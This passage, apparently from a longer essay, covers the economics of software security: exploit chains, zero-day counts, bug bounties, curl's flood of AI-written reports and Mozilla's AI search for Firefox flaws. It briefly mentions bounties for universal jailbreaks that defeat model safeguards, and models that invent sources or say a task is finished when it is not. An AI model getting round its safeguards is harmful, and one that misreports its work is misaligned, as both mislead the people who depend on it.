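Imagine an attacker who needs a flaw that writes to memory, a way to learn the canary and a way to learn where the code is. That looks like k = 3, or a chance of 0.8%. But the canary and the code's location are both secrets that the program keeps in its own memory, so one flaw that reads memory can reveal both. Now k is 2, and the chance is 4%. It gets worse. In all six exploits that Szekeres and colleagues list, the attackers used their ability to write to memory to cause the leak as well, by corrupting something that the program later read out. In that case k is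 1, and the chance is back to 20%, as if there were only one barrier. (Turning a write into a leak takes skill and time, so the extra barriers still add some cost.)

A weakness doesn't have to be likely to ruin the calculation. Let s be the probability that an attacker finds one flaw that defeats every layer at once, for example in an operating system that all of them rely on. The chance of success is then

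s + (1 − s) × pᵏ

With s at 5%, p at 0.2 and four layers, this comes to about 5.2%, which is 32 times the 0.16% in the table. Two more layers lower it only to 5.0%. When layers share a weakness, a defender gains much more from removing it than from adding layers.

Adding a barrier doesn't always increase k either. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki compare two iPhone attack kits that came to light in 2026. Coruna, for iOS 13 to 17, needed six steps: accessing the browser's memory, defeating pointer authentication there, escaping the sandbox, accessing the kernel's memory, and defeating two further protections in the kernel. DarkSword attacked the newer iOS 18, which had more barriers, but needed only the first four steps because its makers had found a way to get what they wanted without defeating the last two protections.

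The table also shows what happens when attackers get better at breaking every layer. If a new tool doubles p from 0.2 to 0.4 for each layer, an attack becomes twice as likely to succeed against one layer, 16 times as likely against four and 64 times as likely against six. Six layers are still the strongest defense, but they weaken the most in relative terms. An AI model that finds flaws in browsers, sandboxes and kernels equally well would have roughly this effect, at least until defenders used it to find and fix the same flaws.

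### Did attacks get more expensive?

Browser makers mostly didn't expect barriers to end attacks. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), people in the industry had long quietly accepted that "bringing exploits to zero was an unrealistic goal". They aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Even those attackers would hesitate to use an exploit casually, because using it risks exposing it.

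The history of iPhone jailbreaks suggests that exploits became harder to build. In the early years, hobbyists regularly defeated Apple's newest protections and published the results. Since iOS 9, almost all public jailbreaks have worked only on outdated versions. Linus Henze was the last person known to have built and published a complete exploit chain alone, and later jailbreaks relied on flaws or exploits that spyware makers had already used. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, who work for a company that sells phone security software, attribute this partly to the growing difficulty. But they also note that from around 2018 Apple and the spyware companies hired many of the best hobbyists, and that anyone who built a full chain would now sell it for millions. Some of the decline in public jailbreaks therefore came from people who could still build them but stopped publishing.

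Published prices have gone up as well. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a remote jailbreak of an iPhone. Crowdfense, another broker, offered up to $3 million for a phone exploit in 2019, and $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024. Apple's top reward for reporting a flaw was $200,000 in 2016, $1 million in 2019 and $2 million in 2025, before bonuses. Google's top reward for Android rose from $200,000 in 2017 to $1 million in 2019.

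These increases are far larger than inflation, and they fit the view that barriers made exploits harder to build. They don't prove it. A price depends on demand as well as on cost, and more governments were buying. Brokers advertise their offers but keep actual sales secret. Apple and Google also changed what a researcher had to demonstrate for the top reward, so the early and late figures aren't for the same work. (How well such rewards find bugs is a separate matter.)

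A high price also doesn't mean that each attack is expensive. A $5 million exploit costs $100,000 per person if the buyer uses it on 50 people, and $10 per phone if the buyer uses it on 500,000 phones. A thief who gets a leaked copy pays nothing for its development. Apple wrote in 2025 that no widespread malware attack on the iPhone had ever succeeded. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki name a 2019 campaign against Uyghurs as an exception, and add Coruna and DarkSword in 2026. Their sharpest criticism is that Apple can't tell how rare attacks are, because it never gave security software enough access to the phone to detect them.

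### Counting zero-days

The barriers have not reduced the overall number of zero-days that attackers use, which should have fallen if exploits had become too expensive for them. Charrier and colleagues count 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for the last five years, which is higher than before 2021.

The count includes only detected attacks. A year earlier, Google had reported 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), and both numbers have since gone up. A later Google tally has 127 exploited flaws for 2025, so either many more attacks came to light or that tally includes more kinds of flaw.

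Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a record low and a steep fall from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening browsers works, though they suspect that attackers have also become better at hiding. Over the same period, attackers turned to the products that companies run on their networks. These made up 37% of the zero-days in Google's original count for 2023 and 48% in 2025, when about half of them were security and networking devices. Many of those devices had simple flaws that let an attacker insert commands into ordinary input. Exploiting these flaws requires no memory corruption, so canaries, randomization and tagging don't prevent it. Memory corruption accounted for only about 35% of all zero-days in 2025.

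On phones, the number of zero-days used can rise because the barriers work, since attackers must then chain several flaws together to complete one attack. Attackers used 17 zero-days against mobile operating systems in 2023, 9 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Several of the chains from 2025 contained three or more flaws, so 15 flaws might represent only five complete attacks. Charrier and colleagues also think researchers recovered more complete chains in 2025 than before, which would raise the count even if attackers did nothing differently.

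Despite their high cost, these attacks are not limited to a few rich governments. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. A vendor can spread the cost of an exploit over many customers, including some that could never have developed one. Criminals seeking money used nine zero-days that year, up from five in 2024. Targeted attacks on iPhones also seem to have continued. *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Apple gave older models its fix for a graphics flaw that attackers may already have used.

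The evidence is consistent with browsers and phones having become harder to attack up to 2025, although nobody can say by how much. Much of the effort an attack required was the time of a few highly skilled people, and that effort may now be falling. Rechsteiner reports that Calif has access to an unreleased OpenAI model for security work. According to a talk by the team, it can produce, within a few hours, phone attacks that need at most one click from the victim.

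## Bug bounties: paying strangers to report flaws

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a vulnerability to the people who can fix it. Bounties turn up a lot of flaws for little money. How much they hurt attackers depends on how often bounty hunters and attackers find the same flaws, and two 2017 studies give estimates of that overlap that differ by a factor of two to four. In 2026 AI made flaws so easy to find that several bounty programs began looking for ways to receive fewer reports.

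### The offer and its rivals

Suppose the company behind the photo viewer starts a bounty. It publishes the scope, a list of the products outsiders may attack and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. The viewer is in scope, but the payroll system and phoning an employee to ask for a password are not. A hunter finds the caption overflow and sends a report, with a picture that crashes the viewer as proof. Someone at the company then reproduces the crash, checks that nobody reported it earlier and decides how serious it is, a job known as triage. The reward usually rises with the severity, and normally only the first person to report a flaw gets it.

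The hunter keeps the flaw secret for a limited time while the company writes a patch. CyberScoop calls 90 days the conventional deadline, after which she may publish the flaw even if there is no patch. If there were no deadline, the company could leave the flaw unfixed for years without the public knowing.

She could also sell the flaw to someone who wants to use it and so needs it kept secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris write in *Taking Stock* (2017) that such buyers will almost always pay more than the software's maker, sometimes a great deal more. The price of a zero-day exploit depends mostly on its scarcity and usefulness, and little on the developer's labor, according to RAND's *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). The photo company probably can't outbid these buyers. But it offers legal money and public credit, and it will pay for a report of a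 crash, while a broker generally wants an exploit that works every time.

Netscape offered the first well-known bounty in 1995, for flaws in a test version of its browser. Few companies copied it until Mozilla began paying $500 for a serious flaw in 2004 and Google started a program for Chrome in 2010. Soon afterwards HackerOne and Bugcrowd began to run bounties for other organizations, and even the US Department of Defense now has a bounty program.

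### Cheap flaws, and who finds them

The classic cost comparison, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner's *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), covers about three years of the Chrome and Firefox programs. Google paid around $580,000 for 501 reports, an average of $1,158 each. Mozilla paid around $570,000 at a flat rate of $3,000, which comes to 190 reports. (SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013) gives 109, apparently with two digits swapped.) Each program therefore cost about $190,000 a year, roughly the full cost of one experienced engineer, who would be unlikely to find that many flaws. The study estimates that the programs were 2 to 100 times as cost-effective as hiring experts.

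That range is wide, and the totals include only the rewards. Google and Mozilla also had to pay people to read the reports, including the worthless ones. Leaving this out seemed minor in 2013, but reading reports later became the main cost for some programs. Herr and colleagues note that people inside the two organizations still reported most of the flaws, although by 2012 outsiders were reporting more of Chrome's critical flaws than insiders were.

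Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found bounties cost-effective, using a large private data set and a statistical method meant to separate the effect of a program's terms from other differences between companies. Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programs, so the finding isn't entirely independent.

A company probably does better to attract new bug hunters than to keep a few loyal ones. Maillart and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found that a hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same program falls sharply with each one found, and that rewards for later finds don't rise enough to make up for it. Suppose the first flaw pays $500 and a hunter has a 50% chance of finding it, so the search is worth $250 to her. If the next flaw pays $750 but her chance has halved to 25%, that search is worth only about $188. She does better to move to another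 program, where she hasn't yet tried her favorite techniques, and someone with different techniques can take her place.

As with OpenBSD, a searcher can stop finding flaws while many remain in the software. Maillart and colleagues also found that new bounty programs draw reports away from old ones, so the supply of new hunters for any one program is limited. They advised companies to point hunters to recently changed code. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) cites several studies in which a small fraction of hunters found a substantial share of the bugs. Those hunters may simply be the ones who switch programs most often.

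### Do hunters find the attackers' flaws?

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ablon and Bogart (2017) tried to measure how often other people find a flaw that an attacker already has. They obtained a private collection of 207 zero-day vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016, which they considered fairly representative of a sophisticated government's arsenal, and checked how many had become publicly known. The share was 0.87% after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year, and only 40% after 14 years. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

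Herr and colleagues examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the records of four software projects and found that two separate parties had reported the same flaw in 340 cases, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, whose records were poor. Most of the duplicates came quickly. By three months the rate had reached 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

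The biggest reason for the gap is probably that RAND and Herr studied different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from professional exploit developers, who had good reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. Herr's came from everyone who sent in a report, and if one hunter can find a flaw, others probably can too. Bugcrowd's figures support this explanation, with duplicates for 16.9% of the most severe flaws and over 25% of those in the next two tiers.

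The two studies also count different pairs of finders. RAND asked whether the public would find what one secretive group already had. Herr and colleagues accepted any two parties, including an outside hunter and Google's own fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program junk data until it crashes. Two people with similar fuzzers will naturally hit the same flaws. (Their first version even counted some cases in which Google's fuzzer had found the same flaw twice. Removing such errors lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points.)

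Both figures are uncertain. RAND had usable dates for only about 127 flaws and never published the data. Herr's count misses any rediscovery after a patch comes out, since nobody reports a flaw that is already fixed. RAND's sample seems more relevant to skilled attackers, while Herr's may be more relevant to ordinary criminals.

The difference matters a lot in practice. Suppose an attacker holds ten flaws, and each has the same independent chance of being lost to a patch within a year:

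| Yearly chance of losing each flaw | Expected losses out of ten | Chance of keeping all ten | Chance that a chain of four survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.6 | 56% | 79% |
| 10.8% (Chrome) | 1.1 | 32% | 63% |
| 21.9% (Android) | 2.2 | 8% | 37% |

At RAND's rate, the attacker will probably lose no flaws during the year. At Android's rate, the attacker has to replace about two flaws a year to keep the same number. Patching does the most damage to attacks that chain several flaws together, because one patch can break the whole attack. Barriers that force attackers to use several flaws therefore also make each fix more useful.

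These numbers can mislead when used to value a single report. If attackers hold 100 flaws, hunters report 2,000 in a year, and six are on both lists, the hunters have removed 6% of the attackers' stock, but only 0.3% of the fixes were for flaws attackers held. RAND's rate resembles the first percentage, while Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws depends on something closer to the second, plus the share attackers would have found later. A low rediscovery rate also gives governments an argument for keeping flaws secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose the flaws the US National Security Agency holds.

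### curl and the flood

AI changed both the number of bug hunters and how useful their reports were. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described the episode on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

curl's bounty began in April 2019 and for years worked much as Finifter and colleagues would have predicted. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, about the same price per flaw as Google had paid. More than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, as people sent in reports that AI had written about flaws that did not exist. The maintainers went from reading six or seven reports per real vulnerability to reading more than twenty, and some of the false ones took a long time to disprove.

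Stenberg first asked reporters to declare their use of AI. According to LWN, that worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, hoping to remove the incentive to make things up.

Money can't have been the whole explanation. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that also paid, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Still, reports to curl dropped substantially at first. They picked up again in March, after curl had returned to HackerOne without a reward, and this time the reports were good. By April the share of reports that were confirmed was back to around 15 or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. Asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg,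 who posts as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

The lack of pay didn't seem to bother reporters. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of March 13, 2026, that none had questioned it since the payments ended. Finding a flaw no longer took weeks of skilled work, and finding one in curl is good publicity for a researcher or a company selling an AI tool. Most projects are less famous, so they may not be able to count on free reports.

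Good reports turned out to be harder to cope with than bad ones, because a real flaw needs a patch, an advisory and research into when it first appeared, while a false report can be discarded once somebody has disproved it. In May more than one report a day was arriving, double the rate of 2025, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them. His wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October made-up reports were practically gone, and that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months involved AI. He announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that curl would handle flaws of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders could help. This gives attackers an early look at these flaws, which curl accepted because its maintainers were close to their limit.

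Most of what the tools find is minor. Every vulnerability found in curl over the last few years, up to May 2026, was of low or medium severity. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and the remaining report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Only 11% were confirmed partly because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg was still considering whether to stay in the program.

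curl also offers a neat example of what Maillart and colleagues found in human hunters. On August 24 Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing more to report. The security firm AISLE then ran its own system on the code and sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. AISLE sells that system and was naturally keen to publicize the result, but an empty list from one AI tool clearly didn't mean that curl had run out of flaws.

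People who run the same tool tend to find the same flaws. Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) give this as a reason for duplicate reports. If attackers use those tools too, the rediscovery rates from 2017 are now too low, and a fix is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker has found or would find. In that case, attackers are also more likely to find a flaw before its fix is ready, so a 90-day deadline seems rather long.

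### Other programs close the door a little

Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, estimates that AI increased both useful reports and noise about tenfold. The proportion of good reports would be unchanged, but a team that used to read 20 reports a week would have 200. In response, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple capped open reports in August after unchecked AI findings had filled its queue (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). In October, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source program. Google considered many of the automated submissions invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*).

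Google and Apple were still complaining about junk reports months after curl had stopped seeing many of them. Both companies still paid for reports and curl didn't, which fits Stenberg's suspicion that money attracts junk. But the two companies also receive reports on many more products, and curl's improvement coincided with better tools, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to payment.

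### Bounties on AI models

AI companies also run bug bounties. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000, including bonuses. When OpenAI opened the program in 2023, it paid for conventional security flaws but not for harmful answers from its models. OpenAI reasoned that such answers are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly.

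Other offers do cover the models' behavior, though narrowly. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025 for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of dangerous questions. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got its model to answer all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement, so they couldn't warn other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

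These offers have the clear scope and clear test of success that a bounty needs. Much of the misbehavior that users run into has neither. If a model invents a source, or says it has finished a task when it hasn't, there may be no attacker involved, and the same request may go wrong only one time in fifty. Such a flaw would be hard for a hunter to prove and for the company to confirm as fixed. The photo company can add a length check and know that captions no longer overflow, but an AI company that retrains its model on a reported failure still has to find out whether the model will fail the same way when someone words the request differently.

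## Firefox in 2026: searching for every flaw with AI

In April 2026, after Mozilla began searching Firefox's code with AI, it fixed more security flaws in one release than in all of 2025. This is the best test so far of whether people can find and fix all of a program's flaws. The AI search found hundreds that years of skilled searching had missed. That autumn, Mozilla was still fixing about ten times as many flaws per month as in 2025, so it isn't yet clear that only a few are left.

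### From a guess to a fix

Anthropic began the search because it wanted a harder test for its models. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that they chose Firefox because it is one of the best-tested open-source programs. They first asked the model Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox flaws. It did well, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data, so they asked it to find new ones.

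After twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free error in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted that flaw, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked them to send everything in bulk. Over two weeks, they scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it had fixed in 2025.

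Mozilla then built its own system, which it describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In earlier experiments, its engineers had asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and point out flaws, but too many of the reported flaws were imaginary. The new system requires the model to demonstrate each flaw it reports. Mozilla starts many temporary machines and assigns each a file to search. In the prompt, Mozilla tells the model roughly that the code contains a bug and that the model should find it and build a test case. The model reads the code, guesses at a flaw, writes a test, such as a web page, that should trigger it, and runs the test. If nothing happens, the model can revise its guess or give up.

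The system compares successful tests with flaws Mozilla already knows about. Engineers then judge how serious each new flaw is, write and review a patch, test it and put it into a release. This is still a lot of work, and over 100 people contributed code. But they were spared most of the made-up reports that had worn out curl's maintainers.

An attacker can use a sandbox escape only after taking over the process that displays a website. So the model is allowed to imitate such an attacker by changing Firefox's own code, as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandbox. Fuzzers are bad at finding sandbox escapes, and Mozilla says AI covers this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

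Models can help with repairs too. Ben Asher and colleagues sent proposed patches with their reports, although Mozilla wrote its own. They recommend checking a patch by rerunning the original test case and running the program's usual tests to see whether anything else broke. Passing both gives good evidence that this flaw is gone.

### April's 423 fixes

Willison (2026) lists the monthly security bug fixes from Mozilla's chart in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a blog post that takes its title from Mozilla's own. In 2025 Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month, for a total of 258. In 2026 it fixed 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April.

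Mozilla's breakdown of April looks like this. It gives the three middle rows only as rough thirds of 111.

| How people found the flaw | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

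AI models in Mozilla's system therefore account for roughly 345 of the 423. The last two rows add up to about 78, more than three times the monthly average for 2025, so April would have been a record month even without Mozilla's own AI search. Some of the outside reporters presumably used AI as well.

The jump from March to April exaggerates how sudden the change was, because the chart shows when fixes shipped and Mozilla put the results of its first trial of Mythos Preview into one release. Still, these are individual bugs, and engineers had to fix each one, so a change in bookkeeping can't explain the jump.

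Some people doubted the figure of 271 because the public list for Firefox 150 credited only three flaws to Claude. A reader of Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) pointed this out in the comments. Mozilla explained that those three came from Anthropic's earlier reports. Mozilla had grouped the bugs it found internally under three other CVEs, which contained 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 exceeds 271 because Mozilla's other methods also found some.

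Of the 271, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means normal browsing could trigger the flaw, and Mozilla usually assigns it from how the browser crashes, without trying to build an exploit. An attacker usually has to chain several flaws together, so Mozilla removed 180 possible links in such a chain, though some might never have worked.

### "The defects are finite"

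Mozilla concluded in April that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find all of them. It argues that fuzzers miss many flaws that an expert can find by reading the code. A defender can't afford to have experts read everything, but an attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months looking for it. If a model can do the expert's work cheaply, the attacker loses most of this advantage.

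Mozilla says that Mythos Preview is as capable as the best human researchers. Mozilla knows of no type or complexity of flaw that humans can find and the model can't, and it also saw no flaw that a top researcher couldn't have found. The second observation matters because defenders would never finish if each new model uncovered a new kind of flaw, which Mozilla doesn't expect. Firefox's developers built it in modules so that people can reason about whether each one is correct, which should limit how strange its flaws can get.

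A program that stays the same has a finite number of flaws, though that number could be very large. The more important claim, that defenders can find them all, has much weaker evidence behind it. A model could find flaws of every type and still miss half of each type. To learn how many it misses, someone would have to test it on code whose flaws are already known but don't appear in its training data. Another model may still find flaws that the first one missed, as happened with curl.

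Two weeks later, Mozilla was also more cautious, writing that it was pleased with the trajectory but had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs. Its April search had concentrated on files and functions that people or automated signals had picked out. The search was therefore incomplete, and 271 is not a good estimate of how many flaws Firefox had.

The larger difficulty is that Firefox keeps changing. Mozilla warns in a footnote that if AI does more of the programming, code may become too complicated for humans to understand. Bugs might then become harder to find at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla calls it essential to keep browsers and operating systems understandable to people. I think its argument depends on this, since the modular design is Mozilla's main reason for thinking that the supply of flaws will run out.

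For new code, Mozilla intends to have models scan every change as developers submit it, and expects this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. For a program that changes all the time, this may matter more than searching old code. In the OpenBSD and Firefox histories, flaws became rarer in old code while new code introduced others, and scanning each change could reduce the number introduced.

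### The autumn releases

Mozilla kept finding flaws. Firefox 158 fixed 77 (eSecurity Planet, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). Firefox 159, released two weeks later on October 27, fixed 167, of which Mozilla rated 108 as high severity, 52 as moderate and 7 as low (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). Firefox 160 fixed 99 on November 10 (窓の杜, *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース*, 2026), and Firefox 161 fixed 110 on November 24, most of them memory errors (OpenNET, *Релиз Firefox 161*, 2026).

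OpenAI was searching Firefox too, and in November it announced that GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, had found 81 previously unknown flaws. Mozilla rated them high severity, and OpenAI suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that the model showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than people had thought.

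The announcement's figures don't separate old flaws from new ones, so we can't tell how many of those 81 were already in Firefox when Mythos Preview searched it, which would be very informative to know. The figures also can't be matched to one release, because Mozilla (2026) credited Amy Burnett of OpenAI with flaws in Firefox 154, in August, and Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) credits her with several more.

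The autumn figures are hard to compare with April's 423 because they count CVEs, while the April figure counts bugs. In April Mozilla could put 154 bugs under one CVE, but by October it was giving each bug its own, so the CVE lists make it look as if Firefox suddenly got much worse. Major releases also went from about once a month in the spring to every two weeks in the autumn, so the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 cover a shorter period than the 271 in Firefox 150.

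Mozilla reported fixing 244 flaws in its major Firefox releases in October and 209 in November. The real totals are higher because it also published security fixes in smaller updates between those releases. Both counts are below the 423 bugs in April, but they may not be comparable. As Braun and Kerschbaumer point out, companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves. Mozilla may also have searched different parts of the code, or spent more or less on the search. A real decline would be encouraging because the models had improved since April.

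### Which numbers would settle it

Even a perfectly consistent monthly count could mislead. Suppose developers add *a* flaws to a program each month, and searchers find a fraction *f* of those present. The number of flaws present, S, stops changing when finds equal additions:

f × S = a, so S = a / f

On average, a flaw then survives for 1/f months. With 20 new flaws a month, this gives:

| Share found each month (f) | Flaws present (S) | Found per month | Average survival |
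|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 20 months |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 5 months |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 2 months |

The program in the bottom row has a tenth as many flaws as the one in the top row, but people find 20 a month in both. In the long run, the monthly count measures how fast developers add flaws, not how many the program has.

The count does change for a while when the search improves. If a new tool raises f from 5% to 50%, it finds 200 flaws in the first month, 110 in the second and 65 in the third. By the sixth month it finds only 26, close to the old rate. Firefox had a surge like this in April, but half a year later the count had still not fallen close to its old level. Three explanations fit the monthly totals. Each search may find only a small share of the flaws, leaving most of the old ones in place. Better models may also have kept finding flaws that earlier ones missed, or developers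 may be adding more flaws than they used to.

The ages of the flaws would help show whether searchers are running out of old ones. If they are, the flaws they find should get younger over time. Mozilla published details of twelve flaws from the spring, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. A third, in the code that lays out tables, had escaped fuzzers for years, although a very small test page triggers it by adding more than 65,535 rows. So the search reached old code. But Mozilla calls its choice of the twelve somewhat arbitrary, and it gives no breakdown by age for the 271. Researchers could work out the ages from Firefox's public code history as Mozilla opens the bug reports, much as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD.

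The repeat search that would test OpenBSD would also work for Firefox, on code that hasn't changed since April. If successive runs of the same model on the same budget found 200, 100 and 50 new flaws, the model would be on course to find about 400 in total. If they found 200, 190 and 185, the model would have found only a small share of the flaws it could find. Mozilla would then have to repeat the test with a better model.

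Two models could also search the same version of Firefox before anyone fixes the flaws they find. If one finds 200 flaws, the other finds 100, and 50 are on both lists, the second model has found a quarter of the first one's flaws. If its 100 flaws are also a quarter of all the flaws in Firefox, there are about 400 in total. This estimate is too low if both models tend to find the same easy flaws, which seems likely. OpenAI's 81 flaws can't be used this way because Mozilla had already fixed most of what its own search had found.

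### Attacks that failed

Mozilla also learned from the flaws its models didn't find. In JavaScript, many objects share a template, called a prototype, that supplies their standard functions. An attacker who changes a prototype changes the behavior of every object that relies on it. In recent years, several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by using this technique against the browser's privileged main process.

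Mozilla chose to freeze the prototypes by default, so that code can no longer alter them, rather than fix each of these escapes separately. When its engineers later read the logs of the AI search, they saw many attempts to escape in this way that the freeze had stopped. Seeing this was even more rewarding to them than finding and fixing more bugs.

Defenders rarely get evidence like this, because real attackers don't share records of their failed attempts. The evidence would be stronger if Mozilla had published the number of attempts or run the same search on a version without the freeze. But this was a serious test, since the models had the source code and searched hard for an escape. One change blocked routes that nobody had reported yet, which a patch for a single escape usually can't do. The individual reports were still useful because they showed Mozilla what to redesign.

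The freeze didn't end sandbox escapes. The models found several that didn't involve prototypes. One used a gap in the code that checks values leaving RLBox, a system that confines third-party libraries within a process.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Most projects don't have 100 people available to write and review fixes. In March, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Claude had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software. Users are no safer until someone fixes those flaws.

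OpenAI's Daybreak program is also meant to help with repairs. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the company has used its models to find and patch critical flaws in major browsers, network infrastructure and operating systems, including FreeBSD and Linux. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project with the security company Trail of Bits, in which engineers review the findings first so that maintainers have less to sort through. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers of access to the models. Most defenders get general models with adjusted safeguards, while approved researchers can use models trained specifically for security work, which also help them test whether a flaw is exploitable.

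The Linux figures show how far discovery can run ahead of fixing. InternetUA reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier OpenAI model had managed 166 with the same setup. OpenAI passed 304 critical findings to the Linux developers with proposed fixes. A maintainer still has to check each fix, and the figures don't include how many the developers adopted. Mozilla's numbers are more useful here because all 423 in April were fixes it had shipped.

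Schneier agreed with Mozilla that this technology favors defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. In March they seemed to have some time to do that, because Opus 4.6 had turned only two Firefox flaws into working exploits. That took several hundred attempts and about $4,000, and the exploits worked only in a test version without the sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues doubted that models would stay so much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them, and by November OpenAI's results on Linux had confirmed their doubts.

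## The patch gap: attacks between a fix and its installation

A patch protects only the machines that have it, and attackers can study it to attack the rest. For years defenders had some time to install patches, because turning one into a working exploit usually took an expert days or weeks. In 2026 AI models did it in hours, before even automatic updates could reach most machines. The documented damage from this is still small compared with the alarm it caused.

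### WannaCry

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network. On May 12, 59 days later, a worm called WannaCry used that flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. The worm couldn't use the flaw on machines that had installed the patch.

The best-known victim was the health service in England, where Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of 236 trusts. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which a patch was already available. The health service's technology agency had told trusts in March and again in April to install it, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether trusts followed such advice. Some other computers ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. Microsoft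 released a public patch for XP only after the attack had begun. Equipment such as MRI scanners often had XP built in, and hospitals had to rely on the manufacturer to update it.

WannaCry's makers didn't need to study the patch to build an exploit, because the US National Security Agency had already built one and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites the 59 days between the patch and the attack as an example of how slow attackers used to be. The delay is better evidence of how slowly people install patches, since a working exploit existed before the patch did.

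### From fix to exploit

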